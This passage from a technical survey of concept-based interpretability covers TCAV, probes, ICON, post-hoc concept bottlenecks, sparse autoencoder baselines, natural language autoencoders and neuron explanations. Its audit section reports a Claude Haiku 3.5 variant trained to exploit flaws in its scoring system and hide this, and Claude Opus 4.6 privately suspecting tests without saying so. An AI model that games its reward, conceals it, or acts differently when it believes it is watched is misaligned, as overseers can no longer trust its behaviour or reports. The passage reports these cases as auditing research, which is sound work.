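The first property is inconsistency across layers. Suppose an analyst has a CAV *v*₁ for "striped" in one layer and another, *v*₂, in a later layer, and let *m* be the part of the network between them. The two CAVs are consistent if adding *v*₁ to the earlier activations *a* has the same effect as adding *v*₂ to the later ones, for every input:

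*m*(*a* + *v*₁) = *m*(*a*) + *v*₂

Even simple networks violate this condition. For example, if *m* replaces negative numbers with zero and *v*₁ is 1, the required *v*₂ depends on *a*. When *a* is 2, adding *v*₁ raises the result from 2 to 3, so *v*₂ must be 1. When *a* is −3, the result is zero before and after, so *v*₂ must be 0. For smooth functions, Nicolson and colleagues proved that the condition holds only if *m* is the sum of a linear function and one that repeats exactly with each step of *v*₁, which is unlikely in a trained network.

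To test this, they measured the difference between the two sides of the equation for "striped" in ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The difference was smaller than for random directions but never zero, even when they searched for the *v*₂ that minimised it. They suspect that CAVs in different layers capture different components of the same concept.

TCAV scores can therefore conflict between layers. In one Elements network, "cross" appeared to count towards the class "solid red squares" in one layer and against it in the next. Classifiers could recognise the shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer, so poor CAVs don't explain the conflict. In ResNet-50, stripes appeared to count towards "tiger" in a late layer, but earlier layers showed no such sensitivity.

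To measure how common such conflicts are, the researchers used a score that is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the effect and 0 if they split evenly. The score averaged 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for ResNet-50. Even splits were rare, at 5.5% and 2.1% of cases respectively, but in 23% and 14% of cases the score was 0.5 or lower, meaning that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

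The researchers advise testing several layers. Conflicting scores are a useful warning, but agreement doesn't guarantee that the scores are reliable. In their melanoma network, the scores for many medical signs agreed across layers, although the researchers didn't trust the CAVs for those signs at all. For "ruler", an object often seen beside skin lesions, the scores indicated a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at another. The two CAVs differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer either.

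A CAV is entangled when it also separates examples of some other concept from their negatives. Nicolson and colleagues tested for this by measuring the cosine similarity between CAVs of different concepts in networks trained on three versions of Elements. When colour and shape were independent, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association. When only triangles could be red, the similarity was slightly positive. When all red shapes were triangles and all triangles were red, the two CAVs were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for a single concept. Colours that exclude each other often had negative similarities, so a CAV for "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green".

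Entanglement also affected the TCAV scores. In the version where only triangles could be red, "red" received a high score for "striped triangles", although colour isn't part of that class's definition. The researchers consider this score misleading because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles and therefore probably didn't use red.

That argument is weaker than it looks because every red shape in this dataset is a triangle. A network could treat red as additional evidence for triangles and never make a mistake. Images of red striped squares, which the dataset excludes, would be a better test. If red raised the score for "striped triangles" on those images, the high TCAV score would be correct.

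A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the image. In a convolutional network, the CAV has a group of entries for each position in the layer's grid of activations, and the norm of each group shows how much that position contributes to the TCAV score. If the concept pictures have stripes in varied places, the norms are roughly even across positions on average. If the stripes are always on the left, the norms are largest there, and the CAV represents "stripes on the left".

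In the melanoma network, the maps for the medical signs were strongest in the centre, where the lesions were. The CAV for "dark corners" was strongest in the corners in early layers, as expected. The CAV for "dark borders" was strongest only at the top, which suggested that the concept pictures were unbalanced. Flipping the pictures at random improved this CAV's accuracy and made its scores significant in more layers, but the map stayed lopsided, so some of the asymmetry seems to come from the network.

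### One unit with several meanings in BERT

Explanations of language models similarly depend on the texts used. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) fed 624,712 sentences from four collections to the language model BERT. For each sentence, they recorded the activations of the final layer's 768 units for a marker at the start of the text. They then looked for patterns in the ten sentences from each collection that activated a unit most.

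Unit 221's top sentences suggested a clear meaning within each dataset, but the meanings had nothing in common. On questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. On a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with dates. On sentences from novels, they described characters taking out or handling objects such as a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie.

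Other units also had different patterns in different collections, with an average of 2.5 patterns per unit across the four. Two annotators examined each list of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for single units, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of those made up of random sentences, so the patterns were mostly real.

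Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. The collections occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction come from a different region for each collection. Within a region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the furthest ones often share a topic even if the direction doesn't track that topic. This would explain why random directions looked as meaningful as individual units. People also differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6.

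BERT does seem to have some directions that keep their meaning across collections of text, but far fewer than you would expect from testing a single collection. The researchers took 915 common words and word fragments and checked whether each became steadily more or less frequent as a unit's activation increased. Within a single collection, this happened for 23–30% of unit–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It happened in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs. If the collections were unrelated, multiplying their separate rates would give about 0.5%.

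They advise researchers to test an interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used varied texts as a partial defence against the illusion. It drew its examples from the Pile, a mixture of many smaller collections, and each set of top examples came from at least two of them. The units it examined each promote one particular next word, so their role should depend less on context. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a unit reaches its highest activations only in one kind of text.

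The BERT results suggest that this is a serious limitation. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a unit's top ten activations in two collections, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, the top ten sentences from the combined collections would all come from one of them. Making a separate list for each collection is safer than mixing the texts.

### Separating correlated concepts

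A probe, usually a linear classifier trained to detect a concept in activations, can be highly accurate and still detect the wrong thing. *CogBias* (2026) describes probes for cognitive bias in language models that were over 99% accurate on new prompts. But only the unbiased prompts included an instruction to think carefully or something similar, and the probes had learned to detect that instruction. The researchers then gave both kinds of prompt the same general instructions and structure, so that the prompts differed only in whether they encouraged or discouraged the bias.

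Analysts can't always construct such matched examples, especially with medical records, where age, income and health vary together. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, argue that probes and CAVs fail on such data because they examine each concept separately. If two concepts usually occur together, a classifier can detect one by means of the other. ICON instead analyses all the labelled concepts jointly, along with the outcome that the network is meant to predict. It divides the variance of a layer's activations into a share for each concept, a share for the outcome and an unexplained remainder, so that everything adds up to 1. The calculation has three steps:

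1. Find the weighted mixture of concepts and the weighted mixture of activations that vary together most strongly.
2. Subtract what this pair accounts for and find the next pair, stopping when a new pair adds less than 1% of the total association.
3. Within each pair, credit the concepts in order of weight, giving each only the variance that the concepts before it did not explain.

Suppose that sex alone explains 20% of a layer's variance and income alone explains 8%, but 7 of those 8 points overlap with sex. Separate analyses would give 20% for sex and 8% for income. If sex has the larger weight, ICON gives 20% for sex and 1% for income.

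This rule is a convention, because the data don't determine which of two correlated concepts should be credited with the variance they share. Rane and colleagues chose it to reduce false alarms, but it may cause ICON to understate a weaker concept that the network does use.

They tested ICON on a skin-cancer classifier that had never seen images with a certain artificial microscope mark. They made nine versions of the test images, adding the mark so that its correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. Although the network didn't change, the share of importance that a linear probe assigned to the mark rose to as much as 12%. Scores from two types of CAV stayed high and fluctuated, while ICON's figure stayed below 1% in the last two layers. ICON could also detect real reliance on the mark. When the researchers trained networks with the mark in up to 90% of the melanoma images, its share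 at the output rose from about zero to 43%.

The researchers then applied ICON to brain scans, where the correct explanation was unknown. One network predicted binge drinking with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed its output mainly to sex, while a probe also identified several health-related concepts. When the researchers retrained the network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were unrelated, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, so most of its advantage over guessing had depended on sex, as ICON had indicated.

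Another network estimated people's ages from brain scans. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the network's output to age and almost none to any other concept, leaving about 22% unexplained. The probe ranked employment status, sex and household income among the top five concepts after age. Two independent checks found no significant evidence that the network depended on any of these three, although only one check could be run for employment status.

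ICON assumes that the activations represent concepts linearly, and it can't name a concept that nobody has labelled. A large unexplained share may mean that a concept is missing or that the network represents a known one nonlinearly. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming ICON's findings with further tests, as they did by retraining the binge-drinking network.

### When an explanation should change

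Whether a changed explanation is wrong depends on what the analyst changed. In TCAV, if the network and the class photographs stay the same, the network's reasons for its outputs don't change. If the score changes because the analyst drew a new random sample or altered a concept picture, the change is a measurement error, unless the new pictures define a different concept.

The correct explanation may change when the class photographs change. For the class "striped triangles on the left", Nicolson and colleagues found that "stripes on the left" had a high TCAV score, while "stripes on the right" often scored no differently from chance. The class depends on position, so an explanation that gave both concepts the same importance would have been stable but wrong. A direction in BERT may also track a topic in one collection of texts and not in another. An analyst who reports that topic is wrong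 only if they present it as the direction's general meaning instead of naming the collection.

Conflicts between layers are harder to judge. A CAV in an early layer may capture stripes as a texture, while one in a later layer captures them as part of an animal's coat, so their scores can differ because they measure different things. But conflicting scores can't both show whether stripes make the label "tiger" more likely. To find out, the analyst needs another kind of test, such as adding stripes to photographs or removing them.

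An analyst can test whether a TCAV score depends more on the concept pictures or on the class photographs by computing it for all four combinations of two sets of each. If the score changes mainly with the concept pictures, the choice of examples is responsible, but if it changes mainly with the class photographs, the network may be using the concept differently in each set.

The probe-dataset experiment did not fully separate these sources. Ramaswamy and colleagues changed only the examples that defined the concepts when they compared CAVs, but in the "hockey arena" comparison they changed both the concept labels and the images on which the network made its predictions. Playthings and roads may accompany that prediction in Pascal images, as grandstands and ice rinks do in ADE20k. Both explanations could then accurately describe the network's outputs on their own dataset, which fits the researchers'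 conclusion that such explanations apply only to images like those in the probe dataset.

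## Whether a concept explanation reports what the network uses

An explanation can stay the same across probe datasets and layers and still describe a concept the network does not use. Later layers may use only some of the information in a layer's activations. An accurate probe for a concept therefore shows that the activations contain information about it, but not that the network uses that information.

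Suppose a layer has an activation *a* that is high for striped things and an activation *b* that is high for outdoor scenes. The zebra score is 3*a*. A probe can detect outdoor scenes perfectly from *b*, but changing *b* does not change the score.

TCAV avoids the simplest version of this mistake, because the gradient here is (3, 0) and its product with a CAV along *b* is zero. But a CAV for "outdoors" that is entangled with stripes may be (0.6, 0.8). Its product with the gradient is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 for every photograph, so the TCAV score is 1. An analyst would conclude that outdoor scenes make the network more likely to predict "zebra", although the whole effect comes from stripes.

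To test whether a network uses the concepts in an explanation, researchers can calculate the output that the explanation implies and compare it with the network's actual output. They can also change the network's activations and check whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

### Recomputing the output from an explanation

Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, compare a network's output with that of a surrogate, a formula that uses only what the explanation contains. They study methods that discover concepts without labels, as ACE does. These methods give each class a list of concepts and an importance for each concept. The surrogate multiplies each concept's strength in an image by its importance and adds the results:

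ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ *c*ᵢₖ

Here *c*ᵢₖ is the strength of concept *k* for class *i*, αᵢₖ is its importance and ŷᵢ is the surrogate's score for the class. If a zebra photograph has a strength of 2 for stripes and 1 for hooves, with importances of 1.5 and 0.5, the surrogate's zebra score is 3.5. If the network's score is 6, the explanation leaves something out or includes a wrong importance.

Kumar and Ahuja keep the surrogate this simple because a reader would have to do the same sum to get from the explanation to the output. Earlier measures used more complicated surrogates. The surrogate for a method called ICE rebuilds the layer's activations from the concepts and passes them to the network's own last layer. The surrogate for ConceptSHAP does the same but uses an extra trained network, with about a million parameters, to rebuild them, and neither surrogate uses the importances.

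One of Kumar and Ahuja's two error measures compares the network's class probabilities with the surrogate's. It is half the sum of the absolute differences, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible. If the network gives 0.9 for zebra and 0.1 for horse, and the surrogate gives 0.6 and 0.4, the error is 0.3.

The researchers tested all three surrogates on explanations whose quality they already knew. At a network's last layer, the network's own weights provide an exact explanation. The researchers started with that explanation, then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally the concept directions too. The error should be zero for the exact explanation and grow as more of it is randomized.

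| Surrogate | Exact explanation | Random importances | Random concepts and importances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Ahuja | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

ICE's surrogate failed to detect the random importances. ConceptSHAP's surrogate did best with the completely random explanation, agreeing with the network's top class for 97.6% of images, compared with 9.0% for the exact explanation. Presumably the extra network had learned to recover the activations from random directions. A flexible enough surrogate can therefore make a worthless explanation look faithful.

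The researchers then tested seven methods on a classifier of everyday objects, with five concepts per class. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) had the lowest error, 0.195, followed by HU-MCD at 0.384. ICE had an error of 0.628, and the worst method had 0.932. On a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, the estimates of the SAE's surrogate differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. One reason they give is that most methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, so concepts found in images of zebras may give meaningless values for a photograph of a sofa.

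This standard is demanding. Someone who asks why a photograph got the label "zebra" may not care whether the explanation also reproduces the score for "sofa". Four of the seven methods matched the network's top class for at least 98.9% of images, but the explanation with random importances matched it for 97.5%, so agreement on the top class is weak evidence that an explanation is right.

The test works only at the last layer, where the network's remaining computation is a weighted sum. At earlier layers, a simple sum could differ from the output even if the concepts were correct.

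Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, use a surrogate model to test which parts of an image affect a concept score. They alter regions of retinal photographs, record how the scores for concepts such as blood vessels change, and fit the surrogate, a model made of many decision trees, to predict those changes. For one source of concept scores, the surrogate accounted for 85% of the variation. The method does not test whether a diagnosis depends on the concept.

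### Accurate predictions from meaningless concepts

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model (post-hoc CBM) adds a concept layer to a network that is already trained. The original network stays frozen. This layer, called the concept projection, turns the network's activations into concept scores, and a new classifier predicts the class from those scores alone. Other CBMs learn their concepts while the whole model is being trained.

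The new classifier must use the concept scores, because it receives nothing else, but a score called "striped" may not measure stripes. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) calls a projection faithful if its scores match the true concepts on the images the model has to classify. This differs from faithfulness to the original network, but without a faithful projection, a post-hoc CBM's explanations of its own outputs are false.

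Researchers have mostly judged post-hoc CBMs by how accurately they predict the class. A small example shows why this says little about the concepts. Suppose a layer has two activations, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and the original network computes the zebra score as 2*a*₁ − *a*₂. Someone picks two mixtures of the activations at random and names them "striped" and "hooved":

"striped" = *a*₁ + 2*a*₂

"hooved" = 3*a*₁ − *a*₂

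A classifier that computes (5 × "hooved" − "striped")/7 gets (15*a*₁ − 5*a*₂ − *a*₁ − 2*a*₂)/7 = 2*a*₁ − *a*₂, so it makes the same predictions as the original network. Its explanation would be that hooves count strongly towards "zebra" and stripes slightly against it, even though the names "hooved" and "striped" are arbitrary.

The same trick works in large layers, often with far fewer concepts than activations. Activations tend to vary together, so a layer with 512 of them might have only 50 independent directions of variation. If the activations lie exactly in a 50-dimensional space, 50 random mixtures will almost certainly be enough to recover them all. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove this for cases where the original network's remaining step is also a weighted sum. If the activations lie on a curved surface, an existing theorem implies that random mixtures can still preserve the distances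 between them. The number of mixtures needed grows in proportion to the surface's dimension but only with the logarithm of the number of activations. The new classifier may have to be more complicated to use these mixtures.

The experimental results match the theory. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random concepts and approached that of the network without a concept layer. Post-hoc concept bottleneck models with real concepts were only slightly more accurate than models of the same size with random concepts.

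### Testing the concepts themselves

Schmalwasser and colleagues then tested the concept scores directly on Elements, the artificial dataset from Nicolson and colleagues. The task was to classify pictures of a single object, such as a red striped square, into 36 classes. The researchers learned the concepts from four kinds of images and measured how accurately each set of concepts described the task images.

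They also replaced the trained classifier with the correct rule for turning concepts into classes. Under this rule, an object that is red, striped and square belongs to the class "red striped square". The rule can't compensate for concept scores that represent something other than the named concepts.

| Images used to learn the concepts | Concept accuracy on those images | Concept accuracy on the task | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, correct rule |
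|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects, as in the task | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 100% | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 82% | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Out-of-domain images, such as abstract patterns | 98% | 77% | 100% | 21% |

The last row is the most worrying. The concepts were only 77% accurate on the task images, and the correct rule applied to them got only 21% of classes right. An analyst could miss this, because the concepts were 98% accurate on the images used to learn them and the finished model classified every test image correctly. The rule's accuracy is so low because a single wrong concept can produce the wrong class. If the shape, colour and texture each had an independent 77% chance of being right, all three would be right only 46% of the time, and the scores for absent concepts can also be wrong.

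The trained classifier avoided these errors because it learned what the scores indicate in practice, whatever they are called. If a high score for "striped" usually accompanies blue circles, the classifier can use it to recognise blue circles. A person reading the explanation would take the score to mean stripes, and correcting the score by hand could make the prediction worse.

Concept accuracy alone isn't a reliable guide either. In the second row it was only 70%, lower than for the out-of-domain images, but the correct rule reached 99%. The learned directions in that row were almost identical to the true ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.47 for the out-of-domain images. The concepts probably had the right direction but the wrong cut-off between present and absent, which wouldn't matter if the rule compared the scores with one another.

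Users of real datasets rarely have true concept labels for their task, so they can't repeat these checks. As a substitute, Schmalwasser and colleagues train a classifier to tell the concept images from the task images, using the network's activations. If its error rate is ε, they estimate the difference between the two sets as 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 if the classifier can only guess and 2 if it is always right. Across pairs of the four Elements image sets, this estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the concepts' actual errors. Users can apply it to follow Ramaswamy and colleagues' advice to choose concept images that resemble the network's own data. The estimate assumes that a concept means the same thing in both sets of images.

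### Random and systematic label errors

Another way to get concepts for a post-hoc CBM is to label the task images with a vision-language model, which connects images with text. This removes the difference between the two sets of images but introduces wrong labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the pattern of the errors matters as well as their number.

Suppose an activation is +1 for two photographs with water and −1 for two without, and a labeller wrongly marks two of the four as containing a boat. The effect on training depends on the label error multiplied by the activation, averaged over the four photographs. If one of the wrongly marked photographs has water and the other doesn't, the products are +1 and −1, which cancel. If both have water, the average is 0.5, and training makes the projection use water as evidence of a boat.

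To test this, the researchers randomly flipped 25% of the true concept labels in Elements. The learned concepts were still 98% accurate, and the correct rule got 98% of classes right. Random flips correlate with the concept to some extent, because they can only remove it where it is present and add it where it is absent. If both happen at the same rate, the scores move towards the middle, but images with the concept still score higher than images without it.

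Labels from real models did much worse, even though every trained classifier was at least 99% accurate. With labels from the vision-language model CLIP, the concepts were 56% accurate and the correct rule got 54% of classes right. With labels from Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from text descriptions, the concepts were 85% accurate, but the correct rule got only 4% of classes right, compared with about 3% for guessing. Grounding DINO often failed to detect the concepts. Most concepts are absent from any one picture, so a model that seldom predicts them can have high concept accuracy and still be useless for identifying the object.

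The researchers suggest ranking labelling models by how strongly their errors correlate with the network's activations. Grounding DINO ranked slightly best of the three tested, with the lowest average correlation (0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3). Yet the correct rule did far worse with Grounding DINO's concepts than with those from the other two, so the correlation shouldn't be the only criterion. All three models may do better on ordinary photographs than on Elements, which shows geometric shapes on a white background.

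### Sparse autoencoders and random baselines

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for language models face similar doubts, because nobody knows which features a real model has. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore began with artificial activations made from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct total number of features and the correct number active at a time, which a researcher studying a real model wouldn't know.

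When all features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. One recovered only 3. The fourth type, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features for each input, recovered 99.9% of them.

In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. Each of the four types accounted for about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features. The researchers expect recovery to be even harder in real text, where features do not occur independently as these artificial ones did.

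They then trained SAEs on activations from two language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, and compared them with three restricted versions. The first had fixed, random feature directions. The second had a random encoder, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each feature. In the third, called soft-frozen, each direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

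The soft-frozen version nearly matched ordinary SAEs. Soft-frozen SAEs scored 0.87 and ordinary ones 0.90 on a test of whether a language model can use a feature's description to identify texts that activate it. When a classifier had to detect a concept from one feature, they scored 0.69 and 0.72. They scored 0.73 and 0.72 on a test in which researchers edit features to change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as which language people speak there.

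"Soft-frozen" is a much weaker restriction than it sounds, so these SAEs could learn a good deal. A minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. A feature that starts at right angles to a meaningful direction can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it and still satisfy the rule, whereas two random directions in a layer of Gemma-2-2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

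The fully frozen versions are a fairer comparison, and they did worse on most tests. With random directions, the editing score was 0.57–0.62. With a random encoder, it was 0.63, but only about 30% of the features had descriptions with an accuracy above 0.7. Both versions explained about 60% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE.

Concept detection was the exception. At one setting, SAEs with random directions scored 0.70, the same as ordinary SAEs. An SAE for Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 features, so some will match a given concept by chance. This is another reason why an accurate probe does not prove that training has found a meaningful feature, let alone that the language model uses it.

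Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs. They suggest that a new type of SAE should substantially outperform these baselines before anyone credits it with finding real features.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE, a test similar to the one Adebayo and colleagues used for heat maps. Heap and colleagues replaced the trained weights of the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers. They trained SAEs on both the original and the randomised models, sampled 100 features from each, and had a language model describe the features.

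In the largest model, descriptions of features from the trained and randomised versions were about equally good at identifying the words that activated those features. As a control, the researchers gave each occurrence of a word a new random representation, and the descriptions did little better than chance. In the smallest models, the scores for randomised versions were relatively low.

A random network can still have features that are easy to describe because it treats different words differently. A feature may respond to only one word, in which case "activates on the word *dog*" correctly describes it. Heap and colleagues found that features from randomised models mostly responded to one or a few words. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests they had become more abstract.

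A description like this may be faithful to the random network, but it doesn't show what a trained network has learned. Heap and colleagues' results mean that an average description score can't establish whether an SAE has found learned features. They studied one family of models and one dataset, and they don't claim that SAEs fail to find such features in trained models.

### Changing the activations

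The most direct way to answer the objection that an explanation describes unused information is to intervene on the network. If changing the activations for a concept changes the output as predicted, the network must use some of what was changed. But Korznikov and colleagues found that edits using random directions can also succeed, especially when the test searches thousands of features for a combination that works. A convincing test therefore needs a prediction made in advance and a comparison with random changes.

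Kumar and Ahuja also warn that the common practice of deleting a concept by setting its value to zero may fail to remove it, or may affect other concepts. It can also produce activations unlike any that real inputs produce, and the network may respond to those unpredictably.

Some recent interventions change an explanation written in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced a method for producing such explanations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. One receives the activations for a single word or part of a word and writes a description. The other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards accurate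 rebuilding, and the resulting NLAs account for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

The method resembles an SAE with text in place of features, so people can read its explanations directly. But an explanation can allow accurate reconstruction without being true or even readable. To keep the explanations readable, the researchers first train both models on summaries by another Claude model, which they prompt to guess what a language model would be thinking about as it reads a text.

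The researchers tested some of the explanations by editing them. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit at the end of the first line, before the model had begun the second. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, rebuilt the activations from the original and edited texts, and added the difference to the model's real activations. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

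This shows that the model used something in the edited activations, but the edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids that problem. The model had to give an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change had a smaller effect. The edit did not mention odd numbers, so the description had probably captured how the model represented the reward. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

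### Natural language autoencoders in a model audit

Anthropic also used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and often before anything in the conversation suggested it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found evidence that didn't depend on the NLA: training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

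Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. They examined 50 words or parts of words from each response and marked the response if any of the descriptions indicated this belief. They marked more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. In ordinary coding sessions, they marked 2 of 50, both conversations about designing evaluations. Making the test questions more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. This suggests that the measure tracks the model's belief, although they advise using it only to compare situations.

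In another experiment, AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained it to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Its training data included invented documents about those flaws. Agents with an NLA could discover the cause without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. But the NLA had started as a copy of the altered model, so it already contained information from the invented documents. Some of what it wrote may have come from its own weights and not from the activations it was describing. This may not matter to an auditor who only wants to find the problem, but it weakens the result as evidence that the NLA's explanations are faithful.

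NLAs also make many false statements. According to figures in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the Opus 4.6 NLA was right in 64% of its claims about a text's theme, 28% about particular people or things, and 24% about details. Researchers can check these claims against the text, but they have no such check for claims about what the model is thinking.

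The post also describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, that compared an NLA trained in the usual way with one that started from deliberately false summaries. The first accounted for 70% of the variation in the activations and the second for 68%, although 99.3% of the second one's claims were false. As with random concepts in a post-hoc CBM, the second half of the system had learned to recover the activations from misleading descriptions. Both NLAs' descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may account for much of the accuracy of the recovered activations.

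Even in the NLA trained the usual way, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the training that rewarded accurate rebuilding. That training did remove irrelevant material. The researchers had added the same sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary, and it soon disappeared from the descriptions. They used one small model and relatively little data, and their NLAs made far more false claims than Anthropic's.

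Successful edits therefore show that the network uses the information in the statements researchers edited, but they aren't evidence for the rest of a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust general themes more than details, look for claims that recur across neighbouring words, and confirm important findings by other means.

### Explaining individual neurons

Researchers could also explain a language model's own neurons instead of training a second network. A neuron here is one unit in a type of layer called an MLP, and it produces a single number for each word or part of a word. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried explaining the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at the interpretability company Goodfire. They argue that these neurons are easier to understand than researchers have assumed.

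Researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of the neurons' activations each time the model processed text. The model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting the next word, rose by only 2.9%. An explanation of the model's behaviour can therefore leave out most activations with little loss of predictive accuracy.

The researchers then traced what activates each neuron and how later neurons use its output. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the others. This approach can handle a neuron that responds to unrelated things, such as one that responds mainly to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes, as long as the neuron has only a few roles.

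AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. A language model given a description could tell apart random text and passages that activated the neuron with 95% accuracy. It could also write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

In the most demanding test, the researchers removed a neuron's activations and replaced them with values that a language model had predicted from the description. The predicted values reversed 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. This is better evidence against the objection about unused information than the 95% figure, because the rest of the network has to be able to use the predicted values. The result applies only to strong activations, and the researchers report that their descriptions are less precise for weaker ones.

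Working with neurons also avoids the problem that an SAE's features may not be the ones the model uses, because neurons are part of the model's own computation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that tracing how a language model produces an output takes no more neurons than SAE features. Their result supports Goodfire's claim that neurons are sparse, but not its claims about how well short descriptions work.

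The 95% figure is less impressive than it seems, because random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron is described as responding to Colorado, it should be easy to predict that it won't respond to text about cookery, but harder to predict whether it will respond to passages about neighbouring states. The figure also doesn't resolve the objection from Heap and colleagues, since a neuron in a random network could also respond to a single word and have an accurate description. Running the same test on a randomised copy of the model would show how much of the 95% depends on what the model has learned.

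## The argument for models that are interpretable by design

Rudin argues that better post-hoc explanations are the wrong goal for high-stakes decisions, and that people should make such decisions with models that need no separate explanation. Her argument has five premises:

1. If a post-hoc explanation matched a model for every possible input, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original.
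2. If it doesn't match everywhere, it is wrong for some inputs.
3. High-stakes decisions, such as whether to grant bail, should not rest on explanations that may be wrong.
4. An interpretable model supplies its own explanation, which describes what the model actually computes.
5. Interpretable models are often as accurate as the black boxes they would replace.

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. An explanation is a second model that reproduces most of the black box's behaviour. If the two models agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, so she concludes that nobody can trust the explanation.

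Anyone who can run both models can check whether they agree about a particular person, but agreement doesn't show that they reached the prediction in the same way. Rudin's case is stronger on this point. Most models that predict whether someone will be arrested again use age and criminal record but not race. Because age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data she has studied, a second model could use race to imitate the predictions fairly well. It would then explain a prediction by the person's race, even though race was not an input to the original model.

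The first two premises apply less clearly to explanations that aren't meant to imitate the network's output. A TCAV score for stripes, for example, can be correct without fully describing the network. Rudin separately objects that such explanations can leave out too much to make sense.

Rudin also gives practical reasons for premise 3. COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts in the United States use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If the people who enter them make mistakes independently at a rate of 1%, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. For a model that needs only three pieces of information, the figure is 3%. COMPAS scores also don't account for the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to find their own way to combine it with the score, and Rudin suspects that many don't know the score leaves it out.

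The argument's scope depends largely on premise 5. If interpretable models made many more mistakes, a hospital could reasonably prefer an accurate black box with an imperfect explanation.

### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

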